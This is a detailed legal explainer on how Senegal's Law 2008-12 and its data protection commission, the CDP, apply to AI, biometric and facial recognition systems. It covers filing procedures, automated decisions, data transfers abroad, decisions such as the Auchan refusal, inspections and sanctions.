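# Senegal's data protection law and how its data protection commission regulates AI

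## The 2008 law and the commission that applies it

Law 2008-12 of 25 January 2008 is Senegal's general law on personal data. It governs how companies, public bodies and individuals may collect, keep and use information about people. It also created an independent authority, the Commission de Protection des Données Personnelles (CDP), to apply those rules. Senegal appears to have no statute on artificial intelligence in force, so the 2008 law is the main one that applies to AI systems. It is still in force, but the CDP wants a new law and decree that account for newer technology, according to SenePlus' *La CDP veut renforcer la protection des données des citoyens*.

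Senegal's 2008 data protection law was a response to computerisation and had nothing to do with AI. The explanatory note to the *Loi sur la protection des données à caractère personnel* cites a new government intranet, the spread of computers through the administration and private firms, and the digitisation of the voter file and the national identity card. All of this generated personal data, and Senegalese law had no rules for handling it. The drafters built on the UN General Assembly's 1990 guidelines for computerised files, Senegal's own framework law for the information society, and European requirements for sending data to other countries. They probably drew on the European requirements partly for commercial reasons, since a country with weak protection has more trouble receiving data from Europe.

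The National Assembly adopted the bill on 30 November 2007 and the Senate on 15 January 2008, and President Abdoulaye Wade signed it ten days later. Article 78, at the very end of the law, leaves its application to the digitised identity card to a separate regulation, even though the identity card file was one of the two that prompted the law.

### What the law covers

Law 2008-12 applies to AI systems through the personal data they use, although it does not mention artificial intelligence. Article 4 defines personal data as any information about a natural person who is identifiable, directly or indirectly, from an identification number or from features of their physical, physiological, genetic, psychological, cultural, social or economic identity. The definition of "processing" is just as broad and covers collecting, extracting, consulting, using, matching, linking and deleting data, with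 or without a computer.

A bank that trains a model on customer records is processing personal data, and so is a shop that compares faces at its door with a list of suspected thieves. A model that forecasts rainfall from satellite images is outside the law. *La protection des données à caractère personnel*, a speech given at Senegal's Supreme Court about ten years after the law passed, counted voices, photographs and fingerprints as personal data, along with records of behaviour such as search engine queries. The law's definitions do not settle whether a trained model, which may hold no readable records, itself contains personal data, but gathering the training data and running the model on real people both count as processing either way.

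Article 2 applies the law to individuals, the State, local authorities, and public and private organisations. It also covers processing for public security, defence, criminal investigation and State security, subject to exceptions in this law and others. The law therefore covers a police facial recognition system, even if several of the duties below do not apply to it.

The law applies to a foreign controller (the person or body that decides to process personal data and for what purpose) if it uses means of processing located in Senegal, even if it has no office there. The controller must then appoint a representative in the country. Equipment that only carries data in transit does not count. This test works well for a foreign firm that installs cameras or rents servers in Dakar, but less well for a chatbot that runs entirely on servers abroad and that Senegalese users open on their phones.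 The law does not define "means of processing", and whether it covers the chatbot depends largely on whether a user's own phone counts. A test based on whose data the company handles would have avoided this problem.

Article 3 of the law exempts processing by an individual for purely personal or household activities, provided the data are not meant for systematic communication to third parties or for dissemination. Sorting family photographs with face recognition software is therefore exempt, but making a fake video of a neighbour and posting it publicly is not, because the data were meant for dissemination. It is less clear how far the exemption extends inside the home. The Cour suprême speech condemned private individuals who install surveillance cameras at home without declaring them to the CDP, but did not discuss whether the exemption might cover some of these cameras. Article 3 also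 exempts the temporary copies that networks make while transmitting data.

### The rules on using data

Consent is the starting point. Under Article 33, processing is legitimate if the person has agreed to it, and Article 4 requires that agreement to be express, unequivocal, free, specific and informed. A controller can do without consent where the processing is necessary:

- to meet a legal obligation;
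- to carry out a task in the public interest or exercise public authority;
- to perform a contract with the person, or to take steps before a contract at that person's request;
- to protect the person's own interests or fundamental rights.

This list does not include the controller's own business interests, whereas European Union law allows processing for "legitimate interests". On paper, Senegal is therefore stricter with private AI developers than the EU. A company that collects photographs from the web to train a face recogniser has no contract with the people in them and no public task to perform, so it would seem to need their consent.

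Consent is weaker in practice. In the Cour suprême speech, the speaker noted that users of the large American platforms must accept terms that include the use of their data or go without the service, which makes it harder to call their consent free. The speaker also worried that the law's exceptions are worded so generally that they could remove much of the protection unless courts and the CDP read them narrowly. The public-interest exception is the most concerning because a ministry can fit most of its work under it.

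Even with a valid ground, a controller must follow the limits in Article 35. It must collect data for specific, explicit and legitimate purposes and may not later use them in a way incompatible with those purposes. The data must also be adequate, relevant and not excessive for those purposes. The speaker's example of excessive data was a telephone operator asking a new subscriber about marital status, which it has no need to know. Automated credit scoring depends on pooling data across sectors, and in the same speech the speaker criticized Senegal's law on credit information bureaus for letting the bureaus do this with data from all of the country's public and private billing companies. A proportionate scheme, the speaker said, would have kept each sector's data within the sector.

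The purpose rule is probably the hardest one for AI developers to comply with. A hospital that collected scans to treat patients, or a telecom company that kept call records to send bills, would have to show that training a model is compatible with the original purpose. The retention rule raises a similar difficulty, because controllers may keep data only as long as the purpose requires, and after that only for historical, statistical or research use. Law 2008-12 sets no maximum period in years.

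Some data get stronger protection under Article 40, which bans collection or processing that reveals a person's racial, ethnic or regional origin, parentage, political opinions, religious or philosophical beliefs, trade union membership, sex life, genetic data or health. Because the ban covers processing that "reveals" these facts, it arguably applies to software that guesses ethnicity from a surname or religion from a pattern of movements, even if nobody recorded the person's ethnicity or religion.

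But Article 41 lifts the ban in ten situations, several of them broad. They include written consent and data that people have manifestly made public themselves. Others cover the performance of a contract, an open criminal investigation, legal obligations and any public-interest task, including processing by a public authority, so little of the ban still applies to State bodies.

The law does not define biometric data, the bodily measurements that can identify a person, or include them in the Article 40 list. It therefore does not ban the use of face templates as such, but requires the CDP's prior authorisation.

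### What people can demand from a controller

Articles 58 to 69 give individuals four rights: to information, to access, to object and to have data corrected or deleted.

A controller that collects data directly from a person must tell that person, no later than the moment of collection, who it is, why it wants the data, who will receive the data, how long it will keep them and whether it plans to send them abroad. It must also mention the rights to see and correct the data. If the data come from elsewhere, the controller must give this information when it records the data or, if it plans to pass them on, no later than when it first does so. This is a heavy duty for a company that scrapes millions of profiles. But Article 58 does not require a controller to disclose that a machine will analyse the data, or how. Article 60 removes the duty to inform for State security, defence, public security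 and criminal investigations, and where an important economic or financial interest of the State is at stake.

To access their data, a person must submit a written request and proof of identity. The controller must then confirm whether it holds data on them, supply the data in an accessible form with any information it has about their origin, and provide the information needed to understand and contest the processing. This last requirement is the law's best basis for finding out how a scoring system assessed someone, though the law does not specify how much a controller must explain. For files on State security, defence or public security, the person applies to the CDP, which appoints one of its members with a background in the highest courts to investigate. The applicant may be told only that the check took place.

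People may object to processing on legitimate grounds, unless the controller is meeting a legal obligation. They may also have data corrected, completed, locked or deleted if the data are inaccurate or out of date, or if the law forbade their collection or use. Article 69 gives the controller one month to prove, at no cost to the applicant, that it has made the corrections or deletions the law requires. In a dispute, the controller bears the burden of proof. The Cour suprême speech described the lack of any deadline for a controller's reply as a gap, which is right for access requests but not for corrections and deletions. These provisions do not specify what correcting a record involves once a model has been trained on it.

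### The commission

The CDP did little for several years after the law created it in January 2008. *Autorités de protection des données (DPAs) en Afrique* (Babalola and Sesan, 2021) gives 2008 as its founding year, but the decree naming its members dates from 29 June 2011, according to *La protection des données personnelles* (Fall, 2017), a presentation by the CDP's head of information systems and inspections. Its first complete year of activity was 2014, when it handled 250 files, according to SenePlus' *La CDP traite 250 dossiers et 43 plaintes*. This slow start may explain why dataprotection.africa's *Senegal Data Protection Factsheet* gives 2014 as the year the law entered into force, a date that does not appear in the law. The law gave private controllers one year from its entry into force to comply and public bodies two, so if it took effect in 2008, both periods ended before the commission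 had members.

Article 6 provides for eleven members, whom the head of state's side of government chooses in larger part than the courts and parliament do:

| Seats | Who chooses |
|---|---|
| Three public figures | President of the Republic |
| One member of the National Assembly | President of the Assembly |
| One senator | President of the Senate |
| One employers' representative | Minister for professional organisations |
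| One judge of the Council of State | Proposal by that court's president |
| One judge of the Court of Cassation | Proposal by that court's first president |
| One lawyer | Head of the bar |
| One human rights representative | Minister of Justice, on a proposal by the State's human rights commission |
| Director of the State's IT agency | Sits by virtue of the post |

Senegal's institutions have changed since then. Fall's 2017 list of the bodies represented on the commission includes a single Supreme Court and no Senate, but there are still eleven commissioners. The commissioners decide in plenary session. The Prime Minister appoints a government commissioner, who receives notice of every session and explains the government's policy and its reasons for wanting a given use of data, but has no vote.

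Members serve four-year terms, renewable once. A term ends early only if the member resigns or the CDP itself finds that the member can no longer serve. Members take no instructions from any authority and have immunity for opinions they express in office. They cannot belong to the government, run a company or hold shares in IT or telecommunications firms. The CDP adopts its own budget. dataprotection.africa rates the commission well for its independent structure, direct State funding and safeguards against removal.

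Those marks fit the text of the law, but they leave out how members are appointed. Six of the eleven come through the executive, including the head of the IT agency, who runs the State's computing and also votes on matters involving the State. At the French authority, the CNIL, assemblies and courts elect or appoint twelve of the eighteen members from their own ranks, according to its *Status & Composition* (2025). The Senegalese law gives parliament and the high courts four of the eleven seats. The head of state also picks the CDP's president from among the members, who elect only the vice-president. Because terms are renewable, a member who wants a second one has some reason not to annoy the people who grant it.

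The choice of presidents fits this picture. Mouhamadou Lô led the CDP in its first full year. Awa Ndiaye, president from 2016, had been a government minister several times, according to a conference profile, *Ms Awa N'Diaye*. *Ousmane Thiongane*, a biography from the network of African data protection authorities (NADPA), says Thiongane took over in March 2024 after designing the head of state's digital strategy as a special adviser at the Presidency. He still led the commission on 3 December 2026, when the business newspaper Lejecos published an interview with him, *Ousmane Thiongane, président de la CDP du Sénégal* (2026). Senegal changed its head of state in April 2024, so he has outlasted the administration he advised. That is some evidence that the protection from removal works, though the new government may have been content to keep him.

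Funding also constrains the CDP. It depends on an allocation from the State budget and can accept foreign or private grants only through a State cooperation body. The State also lends it staff, although it may recruit its own, and Fall listed the State's IT agency as its source of material support. We Are Tech Africa's *Senegal and Paradigm Initiative Forge Key Alliance for Pan-African Data Protection* attributes the law's incomplete application to a shortage of technical resources, training and public awareness. In September 2026 Abdoulaye Tall, who chairs the National Assembly's law committee, called for African data protection authorities to get more resources, according to allAfrica's *Un parlementaire sénégalais plaide pour le renforcement des moyens des autorités* (2026).

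The CDP is more open about its work than most African data protection authorities, which Babalola and Sesan criticised for disclosing very little. It publishes a quarterly notice of its activity, such as *Avis trimestriel N°03-2025* (2025), so outsiders can check part of its record.

The CDP's dealings with the State are harder to judge. According to the Cour suprême speech, the government introduced digital driving licences, which carry the holder's blood group, without first asking for the CDP's opinion. In allAfrica's *Identité numérique* (2026), the commission's permanent secretary, Mouhamed Diop, described more recent joint work with the State's file automation directorate to connect the civil registry with public identification systems. Early involvement gives the CDP a chance to fix problems before officials build anything, but the commission may later have to rule on identity systems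 it helped to design.

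## Getting approval for an AI or facial recognition system

Controllers in Senegal must file with the CDP before they start processing personal data. Law 2008-12 has no separate procedure for AI, so which of its three routes applies depends on what data a system uses and who runs it.

| Route | When it applies | CDP's deadline | If the CDP does not answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declaration (Article 18) | All processing that has no exemption and falls under neither of the other routes | One month | The controller may not start |
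| Authorisation (Article 20) | Riskier processing, including any use of biometric data | Two months | The law treats the request as approved |
| Regulation after a CDP opinion (Article 21) | Listed State purposes, such as policing and taxation | Two months | Unclear |

The CDP may extend each deadline once if it gives reasons.

### Choosing a route

The ordinary filing is a declaration, which is used for processing such as ordinary security cameras and customer databases. The controller completes the CDP's form, promises to comply with the law and may start once the CDP issues a receipt. The receipt does not protect the controller from liability if the processing is unlawful. Article 17 exempts a few kinds of processing altogether, such as a political party's file on its own members, and Article 19 lets the CDP simplify or waive the declaration for common, low-risk processing.

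Authorisation is the CDP's prior approval. Article 20 requires it for:

- genetic data and health research;
- data on offences, convictions or security measures;
- linking files that serve different purposes;
- national identification numbers and other general identifiers;
- biometric data;
- processing for a public-interest reason, such as statistics or science.

Many AI systems meet at least one of these conditions. Face and voice recognition systems, for example, use biometric data. A lender that matches customers by national identity number needs authorisation even if its model is simple. A university that trains a model on personal data for public-interest research also needs authorisation.

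The CDP uses authorisation more widely than the list in Article 20 suggests. The article does not mention apps or platforms, but the CDP authorised 16 mobile apps and 14 web platforms between January and September 2025, according to its *Avis trimestriel N°01-2025* (2025), *Avis trimestriel N°02-2025* (2025) and third-quarter notice. Many of these apps and platforms probably store data abroad or link several files, which would explain why the CDP used authorisation. A company that plans to offer a chatbot through an app should therefore allow time for an authorisation.

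For State systems, Article 21 replaces the filing with a regulation, which the government adopts after the CDP has given a reasoned opinion. This applies to State security, defence, policing, criminal justice, the census, sensitive data such as ethnicity or health, and the calculation of pay, pensions and taxes. It covers public bodies and private companies that run a public service. A police facial recognition system would take this route unless it needed its own statute. The article does not require the CDP's opinion to be favourable, so the government appears free to go ahead against its advice.

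The CDP sometimes requires more than its own opinion. In spring 2025 the national police asked for its opinion on a draft decree creating a DNA laboratory. The CDP had no objection to the decree but told the judicial police to complete the Article 20 formalities once the laboratory existed. Article 21 applies "by derogation" from the earlier articles, so the police could argue that the opinion was enough. If the CDP is right, it could still refuse a police biometric system after the government had approved the system by decree.

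Public bodies follow the same filing rules as everyone else for purposes outside Article 21. The agriculture ministry, for example, obtained an ordinary authorisation for a biometric staff attendance system.

### What to put in the file

Article 22 sets the same contents for all three routes. The file must state:

- who the controller is, or its representative in Senegal if it is based abroad;
- the purposes of the processing and a general description of its functions;
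- any planned links with other processing;
- the data, their origin and the categories of people they concern;
- how long the controller will keep them;
- which department runs the processing and which staff have direct access;
- who else will receive the data;
- where people can exercise their right of access;
- the security measures;
- any processor, meaning an outside company that handles data on the controller's behalf;
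- any planned transfers abroad.

The CDP adopted a general deliberation on retention periods in late 2021, which makes the retention period easier to fill in than it would be with only the law as a guide.

For AI systems, the weak point of this list is that it requires only a "general description" of functions. An applicant need not report how often a facial recognition system makes mistakes, whether it makes more mistakes with some groups than others, or what data the supplier used to train it. An applicant may include this information, but the application is complete without it.

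A controller must file again if any of these details change. For example, a shop could declare an ordinary camera system and later turn on face recognition through a software update. Its old receipt would not cover the change, because the shop would be processing a new kind of data for a new function. Moving a model to a foreign provider would also require a new filing.

Article 23's rule on silence is, strangely, more generous to riskier systems. A shop that asks for authorisation to use face recognition may start if the CDP does not answer within two months, while a shop with plain cameras must wait for its receipt however long the CDP takes. The two-month period can be extended once, but the law does not say for how long. If the extension equals the original period, the longest wait for an authorisation is four months. The default approval mentions only authorisations, so it is unclear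 what happens when the CDP does not answer a request for an opinion.

The deadlines are tight for a commission that held only two plenary sessions in each of the first three quarters of 2025. In the first quarter, it deferred decisions on three files. The law does not provide for deferrals apart from the single extension with reasons, so an applicant whose file is deferred should ask the CDP in writing whether the time limit is still running.

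### Decisions made by a model

Approval to process data does not settle what a controller may do with a model's output. Article 48 limits automated decisions in two ways.

Courts face the stricter limit. They may not base a decision that involves judging a person's behaviour on automated processing meant to evaluate aspects of that person's personality. For example, a judge could not base a bail decision on software that predicts reoffending. The words "sole basis" do not appear in the text, so the decision would probably still break the rule if the judge added some reasoning of their own. Software that transcribes hearings or searches case law is unaffected, because it does not evaluate anyone's personality.

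For everyone else, Article 48 bans decisions that have legal effects on a person if they are based solely on automated processing meant to profile that person or evaluate aspects of their personality. A decision does not count as solely automated if it grants what the person asked for, or if it is part of entering into or performing a contract and the person had a chance to present observations.

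A bank might use a model to score loan applicants and reject those below a threshold, with no employee involved. The score is a profile, so it meets that part of the test. It is less clear that a rejection has legal effects, since the applicant had no right to a loan in the first place. European Union law avoids this difficulty by also covering decisions that affect a person in a similarly significant way, but the Senegalese text has no such wording. If the same model cut an existing customer's agreed overdraft, the decision would clearly have a legal effect, because the customer would lose a contractual right. An automatic approval also changes the person's legal position, but it is allowed because it grants a request.

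Even where the ban applies, the bank can avoid it just by letting the applicant comment, because a loan is a contract. The law does not require an employee to read the comments, reconsider the case or explain the score. Applicants may not even know that a model assessed them, which makes it hard to say anything useful. Article 48 gives more protection where there is no contract, for example if a welfare office used a model to stop someone's benefits.

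Other parts of the law probably constrain the bank more. Article 42 reserves data on offences and convictions for courts, public authorities, public-service operators and legal professionals, so a private lender cannot feed criminal records into its model. Pooling data from companies whose files serve different purposes needs authorisation. In early 2025 the CDP authorised Sonatel, a telecom operator, to share personal data for a credit offer called "Tik Tak". In the third quarter of 2026 it authorised several Citibank systems for credit management and data aggregation, according to allAfrica's *Données personnelles au pays* (2026). It is unclear from either entry whether a model makes the lending decisions. None of the refusals and formal notices (orders to end a breach by a set date) that the CDP published for the first nine months of 2025 relies on Article 48.

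### Using a model hosted abroad

Many companies will use AI models that run on a provider's servers in another country. If a Dakar bank sends such a model a message that identifies a customer, the bank is transferring personal data abroad, and Articles 49 to 51 apply.

Article 49 allows transfers of personal data only to countries that sufficiently protect privacy and fundamental rights, and the controller must still inform the CDP beforehand. The law sets no procedure for listing these countries. Its criteria for sufficient protection concern the controller's security measures and the kind of processing, so they give a bank little help in assessing another country's laws.

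Article 50 provides exceptions for other countries. One allows a transfer with the person's express consent, but only if the transfer is occasional and not massive. A chatbot that handles customer messages all day doesn't meet that condition, even if every customer consents. Another exception covers transfers necessary to perform a contract with the person. The bank would struggle to use it, since it can run an account without a foreign chatbot. The remaining exceptions cover saving the person's life, protecting the public interest and legal claims.

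The remaining option is Article 51, which allows the CDP to authorise a transfer or set of transfers if the controller offers sufficient guarantees. The bank will probably need this authorisation. It also needs a written contract that binds the provider to act only on the bank's instructions. A provider that reuses customers' messages to train its own models is pursuing its own purpose, which is hard to reconcile with such a contract.

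Ordinary cameras need a declaration, but the CDP has treated camera systems that send data abroad as needing authorisation. It did so for three systems in the third quarter of 2025 and, a year later, for vehicle cameras at the fuel company Vivo Energy.

The bank could avoid the transfer by running a downloadable model on a server in Senegal, or by removing everything that identifies a customer before sending a message abroad. In a domestic case, when the telecoms regulator wanted data from Wave, a mobile money company, the CDP opposed handing over phone numbers and transaction details but accepted anonymised technical data. Free text is difficult to anonymise because people mention names and addresses in unpredictable places.

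Article 49 also covers personal data coming into Senegal from abroad. Before a company in Senegal processes such data, the CDP must check that the company protects them adequately. This rule applies to a Dakar firm that labels photographs of people for a foreign AI developer.

### The Auchan refusal

Between July and September 2026, the CDP refused a video surveillance system with facial recognition at an Auchan supermarket in Yoff Layène, Dakar. It was one of four refusals among 214 files that quarter. Xalima's *Reconnaissance faciale dans les supermarchés* (2026) reports that the CDP rejected the project "en l'état" (as it stood), so Auchan may try again with a different design.

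allAfrica's report on the quarter does not give the CDP's reasons, but an earlier case suggests what they were. In early 2025 a company called Harmony Beverages filed for cameras with facial recognition to protect people, property and the surroundings of its buildings. The CDP refused a receipt because it considered facial recognition excessive for those purposes. This applies Article 35's rule against excessive data. Ordinary cameras already deter and record theft, while face recognition measures every visitor, nearly all of whom have done nothing wrong. The same reasoning fits a supermarket even better, because far more people pass through it.

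Auchan may also have filed a declaration when it needed an authorisation, which is required for biometric data. During the quarter the CDP examined 139 declarations and 75 authorisation requests, and it issued 135 receipts and 75 authorisations. The four refusals match the four declarations without a receipt, so Auchan probably declared its system as ordinary surveillance, as Harmony Beverages had apparently done. The choice of procedure could matter in an appeal, which Article 32 allows before the highest administrative court. Article 20 clearly lets the CDP refuse an authorisation, whereas Article 18 provides that it "delivers" a receipt for a declaration within a month and does not mention refusal.

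A new application would face other obstacles. Auchan would need a legal ground for measuring shoppers' faces, probably the consent of everyone who walks in. If the system compared faces with a list of suspected shoplifters, it would arguably process data on offences, which Article 42 forbids shops from doing. Auchan could most easily get approval by removing the facial recognition. The CDP issued receipts for ordinary cameras at Auchan shops in each of the first three quarters of 2025.

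Nor does the CDP object to biometrics in general, as its published decisions show:

| Period | Applicant | System | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jan–Mar 2025 | Agriculture ministry; OMVG (Gambia River organisation); APIX (investment agency) | Biometric access and attendance | Authorised |
| Jan–Mar 2025 | Harmony Beverages | Cameras with facial recognition | Refused |
| Apr–Jun 2025 | Auchan; CBAO (bank); Sodial | Biometric access and attendance | Authorised |
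| Apr–Jun 2025 | Wave Mobile Money | Recognising customers by voice | Authorised |
| Jul–Sep 2025 | Cisix; Ageroute's Kaolack office (roads agency); BCI Mali (bank) | Biometric access and attendance | Authorised |
| Jul–Sep 2026 | Auchan, Yoff Layène | Cameras with facial recognition | Refused |

Auchan may use biometrics to record when its employees arrive but not to recognise shoppers. There are good reasons for this difference. An attendance system covers a limited group of people whom the employer knows and can inform individually, and each of them deliberately presents a finger or face to a reader. A camera at a shop door captures whoever walks past, including children and people who never notice it.

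Still, the CDP seems to apply its "excessive" test less strictly to employers. Badges should make fingerprint readers unnecessary if ordinary cameras make face recognition unnecessary. Yet all three organisations that received biometric approvals in the third quarter of 2025 also received receipts for badge systems that year, Cisix in the same quarter and the other two in the second. The badges may have been for visitors or different doors, and the notices do not include reasons for approvals. But employees cannot easily refuse a fingerprint reader, so the CDP should explain why a badge is not enough.

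The Wave approval shows that the CDP can also approve the use of customers' biometrics. In Wave's case, the customer contacts the company, and the check helps protect the customer's money. Voice now looks like a weaker choice of biometric, because the CDP warned in November 2026 of fraudsters using AI to imitate voices, according to Xalima's *La CDP alerte sur les escroqueries utilisant l'intelligence artificielle* (2026).

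An AI camera must also follow the rules for ordinary cameras. For cameras on company premises, the CDP applies a deliberation of 11 November 2016 alongside the law. It refuses cameras that film employees at their workstations, as it did with K'Serv in 2025 and with a kitchen at Mitrelli Sénégal in 2026. The CDP has also told an enquirer that a home camera filming the public road breaks the law, and in 2026 it refused one man's vehicle cameras because they monitored the road. A system that analyses workers' movements or scans faces in the street would therefore face objections to its cameras before the CDP considered its software.

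### State identity systems

Senegal is digitising its identity records, and the CDP has input at several stages. In March 2025, the civil registry agency, ANEC, told the CDP that its Nekkal programme had digitised and indexed more than 19 million birth, marriage and death records. The CDP responded with recommendations on security and data protection.

In September 2026 Diop, the CDP's permanent secretary, described two options for connecting the registry with identity systems: a single system for civil status and identity, or separate systems that exchange data. The authorities had the studies of both options but had not yet chosen one. allAfrica reported that the CDP also planned to work with the education ministry and other central departments.

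The choice between linking separate systems and building a single new database could affect how much power the CDP has. Article 53 requires the CDP's authorisation for State online services and for linking public-service bodies' files that serve different public interests. Separate systems that exchange data would very likely need this approval, which the CDP can refuse. A single new database might instead fall under Article 21, because civil records reveal parentage, and the CDP would then give only an opinion. But the database would also hold national identification numbers, so the CDP could argue that Article 20 requires its authorisation, as it did with the DNA laboratory.

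A request to link files must state the data, the purpose, the duration and any conditions that protect people's rights. The CDP enters both the request and any approval in its public register. Article 54 forbids links that cause discrimination or reduce people's rights. Read literally, it also forbids appropriate security measures, but this is an obvious drafting error.

In the third quarter of 2025, the CDP rejected "samapièces", a platform from EMS Sénégal that would have let people obtain civil status and court documents without travelling. TheService would have been useful, especially for Senegalese abroad, but the CDP considered the data, which included criminal records, too sensitive for the project as it stood.

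The national identity card's legal position is less certain. Article 78 does not exempt the digitised card from the 2008 law, but it leaves the practical rules to a government regulation. A law of 14 March 2016 has since created a biometric card for ECOWAS, the West African regional bloc, and it is unclear whether Article 78 covers this card. Parliament could have settled this in September 2026, when a bill to amend the 2016 law came before it. Ndiaye (2026) reported in *Assemblée nationale : le projet de loi sur la carte biométrique CEDEAO* that the National Assembly sent the bill back to committee for a second reading.

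### What the CDP says about AI in general

The CDP's receipts, authorisations and refusals bind the applicant. Its officials' speeches about AI give some idea of its priorities but are not binding.

Opening a workshop in Dakar for French-speaking African data protection authorities on 7 September 2026, Thiongane, the CDP's president, argued that African states must balance the use of data against people's rights as AI and cross-border data flows grow. He said that digital services need data protection to succeed and that it does not hold back innovation. He wanted data authorities to help design transfer rules and national data strategies, and African countries to harmonise their laws, according to allAfrica's *La confiance des citoyens, condition de la transformation numérique* (2026). The CDP took a similar position in June 2025 at a panel on regulating AI, which discussed how to gain AI's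 benefits while protecting personal data, intellectual property and the integrity of information.

These aims are reasonable, but a company cannot use them to predict whether the CDP will approve its system. In the speech, as allAfrica reported it, Thiongane proposed no test for algorithms. Anyone planning to install face recognition can learn more from the one sentence of reasoning in the Harmony Beverages refusal.

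## Inspections, complaints and sanctions

The CDP relies mostly on the applicant's own description when it approves a system, but it can check that description through inspections. Articles 25 to 28 of Law 2008-12 allow its inspectors to visit controllers and examine their programs and data. Inspecting an AI system could reveal much more than the original filing. For example, an inspector could open a camera system's settings to see whether face recognition is on, or look at which customer details a bank feeds into a scoring model. Inspectors will learn less if the model runs on a foreign provider's servers and the Dakar office has only a login.

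### Inspections in practice

The CDP's technology directorate draws up an annual inspection programme, which the commissioners approve. Complaints and unusual filings lead to further visits. In early 2024, for example, inspectors visited a pharmacy that had installed too many cameras, according to the CDP's *Avis trimestriel N°01-2024* (2024).

The Terrou-Bi hotel asked for an exemption so that it could use facial recognition to record staff attendance. The CDP refused and suggested magnetic badges. On 29 February 2024, its inspectors confirmed that the hotel had not installed the system. In the same quarter, the CDP authorised a biometric access and attendance system for itself, without publishing reasons why badges would not be enough.

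Most inspections concern ordinary cameras, badge systems and staff files. In the third quarter of 2025, the CDP listed the most common faults it found in routine processing:

- no set period for keeping former employees' data;
- no formal procedure for people to exercise their rights;
- no confidentiality contract with outside companies that handle the data;
- processing that the company had never declared.

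A year later, inspectors found nearly the same faults at BCI Mali, ADM Value and Sen Global Network Services, according to allAfrica's *Données personnelles au pays* (2026). All three had obtained receipts for their staff files in 2025, so a receipt is weak evidence that a company follows the law. Inspections can still change workplace practices. At Huawei Technologies, the CDP recorded the removal of cameras from open-plan offices and repeated that companies may not put cameras in offices or private areas.

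In 2025 the CDP complained that some controllers kept postponing inspections or tacitly refused them, citing remote work, office moves or internal constraints. It sent formal notices for obstruction to the Senegalese branch of the bank NSIA Banque Bénin and to CRDI, an international development research centre. It warned that obstruction could lead to administrative or even criminal penalties.

In that warning, the CDP cited Article 46 as the source of its inspection power. This was probably a mistake, because its other notices cite Article 25 for inspections and Article 46 for journalism. An organisation could exploit the error to delay an inspection.

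### From a warning to a fine

The law sets out the CDP's sanctions in order of severity, with a separate power for emergencies:

| Article | What the CDP can do | When |
|---|---|---|
| 29 | Issue a warning or a formal notice | The controller breaks the law |
| 30 | Withdraw an authorisation or impose a fine of 1 million to 100 million CFA francs (about €1,500 to €152,000) | The controller ignores a formal notice |
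| 31 | Suspend the processing | Urgent cases |

Article 32 allows an appeal against these decisions.

The CDP has warned companies for sending unwanted messages or skipping required filings. In July 2015 it warned Digital Virgo, a French mobile content company, after subscribers complained of being charged for religious and commercial messages they had not signed up for, according to Ecofin Agency's *Digital Virgo castigated by CDP for illegal use of personal data* (2015). In early 2024 the CDP warned the operator of the ride-hailing app Yango for processing data without completing the required formalities.

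The case of Groupe Fauzie Layousse, described in the CDP's *Avis trimestriel N° 04-2021* (2021), shows how a complaint can lead to a formal notice. The company's staff delegates complained in January 2021 about cameras and a biometric attendance system. The commissioners ordered an inspection in June, and in August inspectors found cameras in offices, dining areas, the doctor's office and a room for patients. The company had also failed to declare several systems.

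In the last quarter of the year, the CDP gave the company one month to move the cameras and file for everything it was running. The CDP also decided to publish the notice in the official gazette. If the company did not comply, the CDP's sanctions committee would take up the case after hearing both sides. The company had two months to appeal to the administrative chamber of the Supreme Court.

The commission can fine a company only if the company has ignored a formal notice, so a first breach can cost very little. A shop could run an unlawful face recognition system for years, remove it within a month of receiving a notice and pay no fine. The maximum fine is small for a large bank and does not rise with turnover.

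The CDP has also been lenient about deadlines. In 2019 it sent a formal notice to Free, a mobile operator, for failings that included not respecting people's right to refuse advertising texts. When Free replied, the CDP gave it another month to fix the problem, according to the CDP's *Avis trimestriel N° 04-2019* (2019).

The enforcement sections of the CDP's notices for late 2019, late 2021, early 2024 and the first nine months of 2025 mention no fines, and neither does allAfrica's report on the third quarter of 2026. These sources cover only seven of the roughly fifty quarters since 2014, so the CDP may have fined someone in another quarter. Lejecos' *Données personnelles au Sénégal* (2026) reports that the CDP's president, Thiongane, is now more willing to threaten sanctions because cybercrime is rising.

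A suspension by the CDP could easily cost a company whose business depends on data more than the maximum fine. In 2021 the supermarket chain Auchan had to correct its suspended loyalty programme before the CDP would let it resume. Auchan rewrote its consent form, collected less data and set a two-year limit on keeping purchase records.

In 2025 the CDP issued the Exclusive hypermarket a formal notice and at the same time withdrew the receipt for its camera declaration. Exclusive had not declared all its cameras or the outside company that handled the data. The legal basis for the withdrawal is unclear, because Article 30 provides for withdrawal only after a controller ignores a notice, and it refers to authorisations, not receipts. Exclusive might therefore have had a good argument on appeal.

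Courts, not the CDP, impose criminal penalties. The CDP uses Article 16 of the data protection law to inform the public prosecutor of possible offences. It has cited the criminal code in cases of identity theft, blackmail and threats to publish intimate images. DLA Piper's *Data Protection in Senegal* lists amendments to the code from 2016 and 2021 among the relevant laws.

### The caseload

The CDP's quarterly notices and allAfrica's report give these totals. "Reports" are tip-offs, which can be anonymous.

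| Quarter | Files | Refusals | Formal notices | Inspections | Complaints and reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oct–Dec 2019 | 30 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 12 |
| Oct–Dec 2021 | 144 | 0 | 1 | 6 | 18 |
| Jan–Mar 2024 | 109 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 9 |
| Apr–Jun 2025 | 96 | 0 | 0 | 6 | 9 |
| Jul–Sep 2025 | 90 | 1 | 3 | 8 | 10 |
| Jul–Sep 2026 | 214 | 4 | None reported | 5 | 15 |

The number of files more than doubled between the third quarter of 2025 and the third quarter of 2026. Requests for authorisation rose from 22 to 75, and one of the four refusals concerned Auchan's facial recognition cameras. Complaints rose from seven to 13, but inspections fell from eight to five. NSIA and CRDI obstructed two of the eight inspections in 2025.

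It is too early to call this a steady rise, because the number of files had been falling before 2026. The CDP handled 109 files in the first quarter of 2024 and 105 in the same quarter of 2025, although it wrote in its notice for the 2025 quarter that filings were continuing to increase.

A rise in files mainly shows that more organisations are applying, not that compliance is improving. Most published inspections check systems that a company has already filed. The CDP does write to organisations that appear to have skipped the formalities, but it listed only seven such letters in late 2019, one in late 2021 and two in early 2024, including one to the tax authority about its online services. A company that never files therefore seems to run little risk unless someone complains.

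### Making a complaint

Anyone can complain using a template on the CDP's website. The CDP then usually asks the accused organisation to explain itself. If the answer is unsatisfactory, the CDP can order an inspection or issue a formal notice.

Enforcement works best against a known company that needs the CDP's approval. In early 2025 an employee of Eiffage Rail Dakar complained that the company was tracking his company car. The CDP gave Eiffage a month to correct its breaches and told it to stop the tracking until it was authorised. In July inspectors found that the company had removed the tracking system.

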